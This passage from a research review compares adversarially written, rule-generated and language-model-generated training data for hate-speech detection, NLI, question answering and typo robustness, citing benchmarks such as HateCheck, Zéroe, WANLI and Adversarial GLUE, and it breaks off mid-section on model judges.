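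The variety also took little annotator time. GAHD has 10,996 examples, and seven annotators worked 30 hours each, which comes to 1.1 minutes per example. This figure excludes two annotators who joined for the last round, because the paper doesn't give their hours. Two thirds of the examples were translations or newspaper sentences, which annotators only had to check.

### HateCheck

The English *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has 3,728 cases in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability. The researchers chose the groups after reading earlier studies and interviewing 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen groups contain hateful statements, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain harmless statements that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Most cases come from templates that name each of seven protected groups in turn. Five annotators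 labelled every case, and the researchers removed any on which more than one annotator disagreed with the intended label, along with others from the same template.

The test exposed serious weaknesses in the models of the time. It included harmless negated statements, such as a sentence saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Two BERT classifiers recognised only about 12% of these as harmless, and Perspective, Google's commercial system, recognised 3.8%.

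Vidgen and colleagues' original model scored 60% on HateCheck. The last model their annotators faced, which was trained on the first three rounds, scored 95%. It did nearly as well on harmless cases (93%) as on hateful ones (95%). Perspective got 90% of the hateful cases right but only 48% of the harmless ones.

This is a large gain on another adversarial set, but HateCheck is not fully independent of Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. Two researchers worked on both projects, and the weaknesses on the round 2 list overlap with those HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues point this out, and found 21 HateCheck cases that matched their own entries after removing capitals and punctuation. So few matches can't explain a 35-point gain, though shared ideas about what to write might explain some of it. As with contrast sets, a good score shows only that a model lacks the weaknesses the set tests.

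### Results on other hate-speech data

The same model looks fairly ordinary in the most recent comparison, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on three collections of social media posts and one of machine-written hate. Its average F1 was 75.2, compared with 78.5 for Cardiff-RoBERTa, a model of similar design trained on thirteen hate-speech datasets. Commercial language models, which received only a prompt, scored between 73.1 and 80.8.

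More than half of the gap between the two RoBERTa models comes from a single test set of tweets, on which they scored 82.3 and 90.8. Vidgen and colleagues' model had trained on that dataset too, so it isn't an independent test. Without it, the averages are 72.8 and 74.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial writing, because the models also differ in their other training data. But it gives no sign that training on attacks from trained annotators helped more than training on a broad mixture of existing posts. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, had already found that combining existing datasets makes models more robust, even when the total amount of data stays the same.

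On newer subjects the order reversed, with the adversarially trained model slightly ahead. It scored 63.2 and its rival 61.1 on a benchmark Zhang and colleagues used, which covers six topics, including masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. It was well ahead on three topics and somewhat behind on the other three.

Real traffic is much harder for models than any of these tests. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled random samples of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, 20,000 for each language or country. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. A random ranking's score is about equal to the share of posts that are hateful, which averaged 0.7% in these samples.

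| Model | HateCheck | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Vidgen and colleagues | 98.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 |
| English, best other open model on random tweets | 82.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| German, Goldzycher and colleagues | 97.2 | 64.3 | 19.3 |
| German, best other open model on random tweets | 82.1 | 22.6 | 8.5 |

The research datasets probably overlap with the training data of both adversarially trained models, which makes the middle column unreliable. In English, the adversarially trained model scored near-perfectly on HateCheck but very poorly on random tweets. The margins of error for the two English models overlap, so this doesn't show that adversarial training did harm. In German, the adversarially trained model clearly beat the other open models and was level with Perspective, at 18.8. The GAHD model has about 335 million parameters, three times as many as a standard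 BERT, which may have helped.

Performance drops on random tweets mostly because hate speech is rare. On HateCheck, Vidgen and colleagues' model caught 95% of hateful posts and correctly passed 93% of the others. Of 10,000 random tweets, 70 are hateful. At the HateCheck rates, a model would flag 67 of those and 695 of the other 9,930, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. A model needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful on ordinary traffic, and a test with 69% hateful cases hardly measures that rate. Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the false alarms were posts that were offensive but not hateful.

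GAHD also brought no gain on ordinary data. In Goldzycher and colleagues' main experiment, macro-F1 rose by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD and HateCheck, but fell slightly on held-out posts from the existing German datasets.

### Why hate speech looks like the easier case

Most of the apparent difference between the two tasks comes from the choice of tests. The large gains in hate detection are on HateCheck, which resembles an adversarial set more than ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues tested their entailment models on MultiNLI and HANS and found no gain. On ordinary posts, adversarially trained hate detectors also did about as well as other models or slightly worse, except for the good German result on random tweets.

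But hate detectors seem to have a flaw that is unusually easy to fix. Models trained on existing datasets often treat the mere mention of a protected group as a sign of hate. The German model recognised 35.7% of HateCheck's neutral statements about such groups as harmless before training on GAHD, and 94.3% afterwards. Correcting this error improves results on many of the test's harmless statements, and label-changing edits are well suited to correcting it because they can make a statement harmless while keeping the group's name.

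Entailment has no single weakness of that size, because nearly any word can determine the label. Training on a new trick therefore tends to improve the model less on other examples. ANLI's training data clearly helped on only two of the six stress tests.

Additional rounds help most when they cover something the earlier ones missed. Vidgen and colleagues' data contained few emoji, which can replace a slur or a threatening verb. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) identified this gap with a purpose-built test, so their annotators did not have to find it by trial and error. For *Hatemoji*, they ran three more weekly rounds in which ten annotators had to use at least one emoji in every entry. The resulting 5,912 entries, half of them label-changing edits, made models substantially better at detecting hate expressed with emoji, while performance on plain text remained strong.

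Hate speech datasets also use different definitions of hate, a problem that more rounds cannot remove. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, found that the "hate speech" class in one popular dataset was very different from that class in another. It found no consistent answer to which properties of a dataset help a model generalise. Even descriptions of the same data differ. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists 83.3% of the hate in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset as implicit, whereas the original annotators put only 23% of the hateful entries from rounds 2 to 4 in their category for implicit or subtle abuse. A model can therefore score lower on a new dataset simply because the dataset's creators defined hate differently, so small differences between hate detectors are hard to interpret.

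## Zéroe: character attacks generated by program

People can misspell abusive words to get them past a filter, and a program can imitate many kinds of misspelling. Eger and Benz used programs to build their benchmark, Zéroe. They chose types of attack that human readers can usually see through and applied them automatically to existing test sets, without writing or editing any examples by hand. Only one attack draws on recorded human errors, from Wikipedia's edit history. Eger and Benz rely on earlier research into reading, rather than tests of their own examples, as evidence that people can still read the altered text.

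### Ten ways to spoil a sentence

The paper's abstract mentions nine attack modes, but its catalogue lists ten. The table shows how each one changes the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless."

| Attack | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels. |
| Full shuffle | Shuffles all letters | idaAasvrler tstkaac are harmless. |
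| Intruders | Inserts symbols or spaces between letters | For example, at:ta:ck:s and h}ar}m}less |
| Disemvowel | Removes the vowels | dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss. |
| Truncate | Cuts off the last letter | Adversaria attack are harmles. |
| Segment | Joins neighbouring words | Adversarial attacksare harmless. |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces letters with neighbours on the keyboard | Adverssrial attaxks are harmless. |
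| Natural typo | Substitutes an error from Wikipedia's edit history | Adversarial attacs rae harmless. |
| Phonetic | Respells a word so that it sounds similar | Advorcariel attaks are harmless. |
| Visual | Replaces letters with similar-looking symbols | For example, ķ for k and ā for a |

Most of these rules take a few lines of code. The phonetic attack needs two neural networks, one to turn a spelling into a pronunciation and one to turn the pronunciation back into a spelling. The visual attack uses another network, trained to represent images of about 65,000 characters, and replaces a letter with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in that representation.

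The perturbation probability, p, sets how strong an attack is. The program goes through the words of a text in random order, changes each with probability p, and stops once it has changed a fraction p of the words. In a ten-word sentence with p = 0.5, it changes at most five words, and about 4.4 on average. Eger and Benz used p values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

The same p can damage the text by very different amounts in different attacks, because some attacks apply p a second time inside each selected word. The visual attack replaces each letter of a selected word with probability p, so it alters about p² of all the letters, which is 4% at p = 0.2 and 64% at p = 0.8. Truncation removes one letter from each selected word, whatever the value of p.

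### What the attacks did to RoBERTa

Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa separately on part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), NLI (using SNLI) and toxic comment detection. The score for toxic comment detection is the AUC, on which guessing gives 50%. The table shows scores at the lowest and highest attack levels.

| Attack | Tagging, p = 0.2 | Tagging, p = 0.8 | NLI, p = 0.2 | NLI, p = 0.8 | Toxic, p = 0.2 | Toxic, p = 0.8 |
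|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 96.7 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 93 | 93 |
| Visual | 80.5 | 22.4 | 53.1 | 34.4 | 86 | 48 |
| Intruders | 81.4 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 34.7 | 91 | 66 |
| Full shuffle | 82.1 | 40.5 | 70.4 | 38.4 | 90 | 74 |
| Disemvowel | 85.2 | 44.7 | 72.2 | 41.0 | 91 | 79 |
| Keyboard typo | 85.1 | 41.0 | 76.9 | 44.2 | 92 | 84 |
| Inner shuffle | 86.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 90 | 82 |
| Natural typo | 85.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 | 56.3 | 92 | 90 |
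| Segment | n/a | n/a | 86.1 | 69.1 | 93 | 91 |
| Truncate | 88.6 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 72.0 | 90 | 83 |
| Phonetic | 90.6 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 93 | 91 |

The strongest visual and intruder attacks reduced NLI accuracy to the level of guessing. Even at p = 0.2, the visual attack lowered accuracy by 37 points while altering only about one letter in 25. Truncation at that level removes a similar share of the letters, but accuracy fell by only about 11 points. Eger and Benz suggest that unfamiliar symbols lower accuracy so much partly because RoBERTa splits unfamiliar words into many small pieces. A long text can then exceed the model's maximum length and lose its ending.

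Across all the attacks, performance fell roughly in line with the number of characters changed. The phonetic attack lowered performance only a little, probably because the program often returned the original spelling or discarded its result. Full shuffling is the least fair test, since Eger and Benz did not expect people to read such text easily either.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

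The obvious defence is to add attacked examples to the training data. This costs almost nothing when a program makes the examples, but a defender rarely knows which attack will come next. Eger and Benz therefore compared training on the tested attack with training on other attacks. The most realistic setup is leave-one-attack-out training, in which the model is trained on every attack except the one in the test. The table gives the average gain from each kind of training, in points, over all attacks and levels.

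| Attacks in the training data | Tagging | NLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested attack | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All attacks except the tested one | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One different attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The paper defines these gains as changes in relative score, which is the score under attack divided by the score on clean text. Its detailed results show that the figures for tagging and NLI are in accuracy points instead. This makes little difference because both clean scores are above 90%.

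The attacks lowered NLI accuracy by 28 points on average, and leave-one-attack-out training recovered about a third of that loss. In tagging, it recovered 4 of the 30 points lost. Adversarial training thus helped much more on new examples made the same way than on other adversarial sets. The defended models also did about one point worse on clean text in both tasks.

The toxic-comment gains transfer less than they appear to. The detailed results imply averages of about 10, 6 and 6 points instead of 12, 9 and 7. Training on attacked comments also raised the score on clean comments, from 93 to at least 96, so perhaps half of the gain from other attacks is unrelated to resisting them. None of the experiments tests transfer between tasks, because each task had its own model.

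From the tagging results, Eger and Benz sorted the attacks into three clusters whose members help defend against one another:

- truncation, disemvowelling, keyboard typos, natural typos, intruders and visual attacks, which remove, replace or insert characters;
- the two shuffles, which change the order of the letters;
- phonetic attacks, which respell whole words.

In the first cluster, training the tagger on natural typos raised its accuracy under the strongest intruder attack from 18.2% to 47.7%, while training on full shuffles lowered it to 10.5%. The visual attack fits this cluster less well, since almost any training helped against it. The shuffle cluster is clear in NLI, where training on full shuffles raised accuracy on the strongest inner shuffles from 51.6% to 78.1%. But in tagging, the same training added less than four points, and training on text without vowels helped more.

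Training on one closely related attack can help as much as training on a large mixture. NLI accuracy under the strongest keyboard typos was 61.8% both after training on natural typos alone and after training on all nine attacks other than keyboard typos. Training on a mixture can also lower accuracy. On the strongest segmentation attack, NLI accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.8% after training on the nine other attacks.

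### When people substitute the words

People can also write label-preserving attacks by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowd workers attacked a RoBERTa sentiment model by replacing words in 170 film reviews. They could not add or delete words and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change they saw the model's new prediction, and colours marked the words that influenced it most. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The table compares the workers with four programs that attacked the same reviews.

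| Attacker | Reviews that fooled the model | Of these, original sentiment kept | Mean queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Workers needed far fewer tries than the programs, but their successes were much less likely to be valid. A worker who can choose any replacement may find it easiest to change the model's answer by changing the review's opinion. The programs choose from words that have a similar meaning or fit the context, which limits how much they can change the review's meaning. In one review, a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and TextFooler changed it to "neatest". Both versions fooled the model, but readers still found the review negative. Among the valid successes, readers saw no significant difference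 in naturalness between the workers' reviews and the programs'.

Workers needed fewer queries, but this saves little money because querying a small model costs almost nothing. Each worker received $12.40. The success and validity rates imply about 48 valid attacks, so each valid attack cost roughly $11, excluding the cost of checking it. The final four reviews took workers 111 minutes on average, though that may include breaks. The best programs were cheaper and more reliable than people at swapping words without changing the label.

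### How many automatic attacks survive checking

TextFooler's 93% is probably too high for automatic attacks in general. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of attack programs on sentiment, NLI and paraphrase data and rejected around 90% of the successful attacks. According to the abstract, these examples had changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the breakdown in the paper reflects less badly on the attacks.

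Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. They dropped attacks that fooled one model but not two others, and word substitutions that altered more than 15% of a text. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four chose the original label. This step removed 50% to 70% of the examples they read, 30% to 40% because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label.

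That is still far worse than the result for film reviews. Mozes and colleagues averaged the ratings and checked only whether the average fell on the right side of neutral, which is an easier test than requiring four out of five people to agree. Long reviews also contain many other clues to the writer's opinion, while in NLI a single synonym can change the answer. On MultiNLI, TextFooler fooled the models in 61.5% of attempts, but only 1.6% of attempts produced an example that passed all the checks. TextBugger, which makes misspellings such as "fo01ish", reached 8.9%. Annotators also agreed more about its examples, so misspelling a word evidently preserves the label more reliably than replacing it.

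Models also scored higher on the misspellings than on adversarial examples written by people. DeBERTa, the best model Wang and colleagues tested, scored 74.9% on the typo attacks and 22.8% on a sample from ANLI. Both sets contain examples selected because they had fooled earlier models, so neither score measures how often DeBERTa would fail on ordinary text.

### Character noise and recent models

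Large language models handle misspellings much better than RoBERTa did, but not perfectly. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the word-level changes, such as typos and altered spacing, the most harmful lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos alone lowered Opus's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%.

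Romanou and colleagues' edits were almost always valid. A language model and three experts checked samples, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. The main difference from *Adversarial GLUE* is that Romanou and colleagues didn't search for edits that fooled a model. An attack program keeps editing the text until the model's answer changes, which can happen because the edits changed the text's meaning.

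Robustness to typos varies as much between tasks as between models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with typos based on the keyboards of 12 languages. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' NLI accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning fell more, from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

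In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in a newer model. They changed one character in 10% of the words. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With extended reasoning turned on, keyboard errors lowered it from 90.5% to 75.8%. The study used only 100 questions per benchmark, so this result at most suggests that reasoning makes the problem worse.

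Some of these losses occur because the attack changes the question, not because the model fails to read misspelled text. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, four smaller models failed 77% of the problems they had previously solved when a character swap involved a number, and 33% otherwise. Changing 14 to 41 changes the correct answer, but the program still grades the model against the original answer. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by not introducing typos into numbers.

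Correcting the text before the model reads it has given mixed results. Zhu and colleagues found that a spelling checker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard errors on BoolQ but made results worse when letters had been swapped. Using Llama-3.1-8B to repair its own input reduced its accuracy on BoolQ with keyboard errors from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a paper on a French benchmark, reports that restoring the text improved accuracy.

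The best models can read heavily damaged text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of the GSM8K problems, a more systematic version of Zéroe's intruder attack. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each original character, the scores were 70.6% and 2.2%. When Qwen ran without extended reasoning, adding an example of how to recover the clean text to the prompt raised its accuracy with one inserted character from 43.4% to 78.8%. That single example recovered most of the loss, whereas RoBERTa had needed a new training set to learn to resist an attack.

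### What rules save, and the edits they cannot make

Once someone has written a rule, applying it takes almost no effort. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers 68 ready-made edits, including Zéroe-style typos, missing vowels and look-alike letters. The edits that don't need a language model take a median of 23.8 microseconds, so a program could make a million of them in about 24 seconds. The experts who wrote contrast sets typically took three minutes per edit, a rate at which a million edits would take 50,000 hours. Rules also make it easy to repeat a test exactly or to vary its strength, as Eger and Benz did with p.

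The savings are smaller if people have to check the results. For misspellings that don't change numbers, checking a sample may be enough, but synonyms need much more checking. In Tran's test on six texts, a language model rated all of the formatting edits and 74% of the word edits as preserving the meaning.

Rules are much less useful for edits that change the label, because a program has no general way to determine the new label. Moving the two dogs from the field to a house contradicts "There are animals outdoors", but moving them to a beach does not, and a rule that swaps nouns cannot distinguish the two edits.

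## Language models as writers of edits and adversarial examples

A language model can write an edit in seconds and, unlike a rule, can often detect whether the edit changes the correct label. But some of its edits fail to make the new label correct, and any that are given that label anyway become mislabeled training examples. The savings therefore depend on how often the model fails and how much it costs to find the failures.

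### The usual pipeline

Most projects go through four steps:

1. Choose a seed example and a new label.
2. Prompt a language model to make that label correct while changing as little as possible.
3. Discard failed edits with a classifier, or with a second language model that acts as a judge.
4. Check a sample by hand.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* uses a prompt typical of step 2. The model must find the words that determine the label, think of replacements that would produce the new label, and substitute them. The prompt's worked example is meant to turn an entailment into a neutral pair by changing "man" to "student" in the premise "A woman is talking to a man." But the hypothesis mentions brown hair and a backpack, which the premise does not, so the pair was already neutral and the edit does not change its label.

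The filter in step 3 can also remove the most useful edits. A classifier trained on the original data keeps a correct edit only if it already gives the right answer for it, so it discards the edits that would expose its weaknesses.

### Generated questions

Bartolo and colleagues, who had paid about 75 cents for each question in *Beat the AI*, were among the first to generate more adversarial questions automatically. Their pipeline in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) selects passages, finds possible answers in them, generates questions, and filters or relabels the results. Training on the generated questions raised F1 on the human-written adversarial test by 3.7 points over the previous best model. It also improved results on ordinary questions, in nine of the twelve MRQA datasets.

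When crowd workers then attacked the model, they fooled it in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. This is stronger evidence than the score on the fixed test, because the workers could look for new weaknesses. The pipeline still started from questions that people had written.

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, prompted general-purpose language models instead of training a question writer. For each SQuAD question, they retrieved related passages and chose the one that led to the most similar question. Each language model then wrote a new question and answer about that passage. A filter removed questions that the passage could not answer, but they restored a question if at least two of three question-answering models agreed with the generated answer. This left roughly 50,000 to 70,000 examples per language model. These are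 edits only in a loose sense, since the passage changes along with the question.

The table gives exact match (EM) for a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD alone and with added questions from three generators. RGF is an earlier method that uses a specially trained T5 model.

| Test questions | SQuAD alone | With RGF | With GPT-NeoxT | With Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.0 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
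| SQuAD with Jia and Liang's added sentences | 66.6 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| TriviaQA | 39.1 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 45.4 |
| HotpotQA | 48.2 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| NaturalQuestions | 41.9 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| NewsQA | 42.2 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| BioASQ | 47.9 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 51.3 |

Across the six outside test sets, the average gain was 1.9 to 4.2 points for the six language models and 2.9 for RGF. The gains were larger on ordinary questions from other sources than on the adversarial set, and almost zero on NewsQA, whose questions often require combining several sentences.

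Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the generated questions, but their figures support this only weakly. Questions from LLaMA and Alpaca differed from their seed questions by about the same amount, yet LLaMA's brought an average gain of 4.1 points and Alpaca's only 1.9. The tens of thousands of new passages may also have helped on their own. Separating the two effects would have required a model trained on the same number of ordinary questions about those passages.

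### WANLI: a model writes and people label

In *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 wrote new NLI pairs and crowd workers decided on the labels, so the researchers did not have to rely on the model to label its own examples correctly.

To build the WANLI dataset, Liu et al. (2022) began with a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and drew seeds from the quarter of pairs on which its confidence in the correct label had varied most during training. To each seed they added the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly, then asked GPT-3 to continue the pattern. One seed paired a 5 percent chance that a part has no defect with a 95 percent chance that it has one. GPT-3 generated the pair "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

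A filter then kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa was least settled. For a pair x, with copies of the model saved after each of E rounds of training, it computed

σ(x) = max over labels y of SD[p₁(y | x), ..., p_E(y | x)]

where SD is the standard deviation and p_e(y | x) is the probability that copy e gives to label y. Suppose three copies give "neutral" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.21, so the pair scores at least that much. A pair on which all copies are confident scores near zero. The filter therefore favours the uncertain cases that an ordinary classifier filter tends to discard, and it leaves the correct label to people.

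Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. They could revise the text, but the researchers asked for minimal changes because workers who revised freely in pilot runs had reintroduced the familiar artifacts. Of the 107,885 pairs that remained, workers had revised only 3.5%. When two workers chose different labels for an unrevised pair, the researchers picked one of the labels at random. Many of these pairs were open to interpretation. For example, one label depended on whether a crime rate that has dropped by "almost half" has dropped by half.

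Each kept pair thus required 2.2 reviews. At 15 cents a review, the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid for checking NLI edits, reviewing would cost 33 cents per kept pair. This illustrative figure excludes the cost of running GPT-3. It is about what Vania and colleagues paid for one new, unchecked hypothesis, and about a third of the average cost of a human edit in Kaushik and colleagues' data.

The table shows how RoBERTa did on other tests after training on MultiNLI, on MultiNLI and ANLI together, or on WANLI. "Labels" is the number of possible answers.

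| Test | Labels | MultiNLI (393,000 pairs) | MultiNLI and ANLI (556,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made diagnostic set | 3 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.7 |
| FEVER | 3 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| ANLI | 3 | 32.4 | 53.8 | 41.1 |
| HANS | 2 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| QNLI | 2 | 52.7 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
| Winograd NLI | 2 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 67.3 |
| NQ-NLI | 2 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 2 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 85.2 |

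Models trained on WANLI did better than models trained on MultiNLI on all eight tests, with about a quarter as many pairs. They also did better than models trained on MultiNLI and ANLI combined on every test except FEVER and ANLI's own. Models trained on ANLI alone scored 80.6% on HANS and 77.1% on BIG-Bench NLI, well below those trained on WANLI. Machine-written pairs that needed some labelling therefore transferred better than pairs that people had worked hard to write against a live model.

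The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The largest gains were on two-label tests, where a model predicts only whether the premise entails the hypothesis. On the three tests with three labels, the gain over MultiNLI was between 1.8 and 8.7 points. Only 15% of WANLI's pairs are contradictions, because GPT-3 had difficulty imitating them, and nearly half are neutral. Training on that mixture could change how often a model predicts entailment, which would directly affect its scores on the two-label tests.

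Liu and colleagues could not afford to vary the steps one at a time, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from GPT-3's writing, the choice of difficult seeds or the filter. The pairs also have artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, above the 33.3% expected from guessing but below the 49.6% scored on an equally large sample of MultiNLI.

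### Human edits against ChatGPT's

WANLI's pairs are new examples, whereas *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits of existing texts. The task was to change a sexist or hateful text so that it no longer was or, for hate speech only, to make a non-hateful text hateful. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote the human hate-speech edits. ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, an older system based on GPT-2, produced the machine edits.

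The researchers trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data in each condition. Edits made up half of the hate-speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. They tested the models on HateCheck and several datasets from other sources. Human edits gave the best average result for hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to the human ones, but those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice transferred poorly.

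Much of the difference probably comes from wrong labels. Sen and colleagues assumed that every machine edit had changed the label, and afterwards two of them checked 100 edits per generator for each task. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits. Judging by the overall figures, the other two generators failed in about 80%. Flan-T5, for instance, changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that they are less willing, which is also sexist.

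ChatGPT's failure rate implies that about a fifth of all labels in its hate-speech training set were wrong. The human edits had passed a manual check, but ChatGPT's edits were unchecked, so the comparison does not show how ChatGPT's edits would have done after a similar check. ChatGPT also refused some requests for hateful text. It changed 14.5 words or word pieces per hate-speech edit, compared with 6.7 for people.

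### Topics and entailment in six languages

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* used three newer models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, to edit NLI pairs and sentences from the topic dataset SIB200 in six languages. Writing the NLI edits for one language took 9 to 17 hours of computing. The researchers then trained a multilingual BERT with and without the edits. The table gives accuracy on English after training on English data only.

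| Test | No edits | With Qwen's edits | With Gemma's edits | With Llama's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, ordinary | 83.8 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 83.8 |
| Topic, human edits | 68 | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| NLI, ordinary | 68.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| NLI, human edits | 38 | 26 | 34 | 34 |

The human NLI edits came from Kaushik and colleagues, and the researchers' own annotators wrote the human topic edits. On topic classification, training on machine edits prepared the classifier well for human edits and changed its accuracy on ordinary examples little. On NLI, it raised accuracy on ordinary examples by one to three points but lowered accuracy on the human edits.

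The loss on NLI is weak evidence. All the scores on human edits are even numbers, as they would be if the test set had 50 examples. The standard error would then be about seven points, and two of the three losses would amount to two examples each. The starting score of 38% is also barely above guessing. When the researchers trained on all six languages and translated the English edits into the other five, accuracy on the English human edits rose from 38% to 40% with each generator. The gain on topics is more convincing, because it would amount to at least seven examples for every generator. But it largely disappeared with the translated edits. Accuracy on the English human topic edits was 78% without machine edits and between 76% and 82% with them.

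The difference between the tasks fits earlier results. Replacing a few subject words can turn a sentence about sport into one about travel, but an NLI edit has to produce a particular relation to another sentence. The English topic edits changed a classifier's prediction in 87% to 92% of cases, and the NLI edits in 43% to 51%. A changed prediction does not always mean that the correct label changed, and the study found that many topic edits changed the prediction without really changing the topic. The training labels came from the same model that wrote the edits, and nobody else had confirmed them.

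### Did the label really change?

Researchers often report a label flip rate, the share of edits whose label differs from the seed's:

LFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(y′ₖ ≠ yₖ)

Here N is the number of edits, yₖ is the seed's correct label, y′ₖ is the label that a judge gives the edit, and the function 1 equals one when the two labels differ and zero otherwise. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth or Twist?* that the result depends heavily on the judge. They collected five language models' edits of news articles, film reviews and SNLI pairs, tested 15 judge models, and had 90 people label samples of 45 edits.

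With one prompting method, Llama 3 70B's edits produced these flip rates:

| Edited texts | According to people | According to seven judge models |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 64% | 43% to 66% |
| Film reviews | 42% | 74% to 86% |
| SNLI pairs | 100% | 63% to 84% |

The judges reported far too many flips for film reviews and too few for SNLI, so no single correction would fix both errors. Even the best judges' flip rates differed from people's by an average of 22.8 percentage points. This compares only overall rates, so a judge could report the right rate and still be wrong about which edits had failed.

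Judge models trained on the dataset in question agreed least with people, although they were the most accurate on ordinary examples. A BERT trained on the news dataset labelled 95% of ordinary articles correctly, but by its labels only 35% of Qwen2.5-7B's news edits had changed topic, while people judged that 80% had. General language models from a different family than the generator agreed with people more closely.

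The human labels also have problems. Annotators marked every sampled SNLI edit as flipped, for all five generators, which is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords misled the annotators. Any label other than the original counted as a flip, so someone choosing among the three NLI labels at random would report a flip two thirds of the time. Some edits have no clear label. One replaced "batters" with "deals" and "innings" with "quarters" in a report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson, and the resulting article doesn't properly fit either sport or business.

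Wang and colleagues also trained BERT on 500 seeds and 500 edits, using labels from each judge, and compared it with BERT trained on the seeds alone. Almost all of the 35 combinations of generator and judge improved accuracy on the ordinary tests, though another 500 ordinary examples might have done so too. On the edits that people had labelled, all 35 improved results for film reviews and 23 for SNLI, but all 35 lowered accuracy for news, where the baseline was already only 30.7%. Doubling the training set with machine edits therefore did not reliably help, even on new examples made the same way.

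### Two model judges against five people

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, November 2026) tested judges more directly. Klein needed edits that changed one attribute of a text and left another alone, and used judges to filter them. To check the filter, Klein used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of, for example, the food or the service. Five other workers had labelled both opinions in every version, so Klein could compare the judges with people on each edit.

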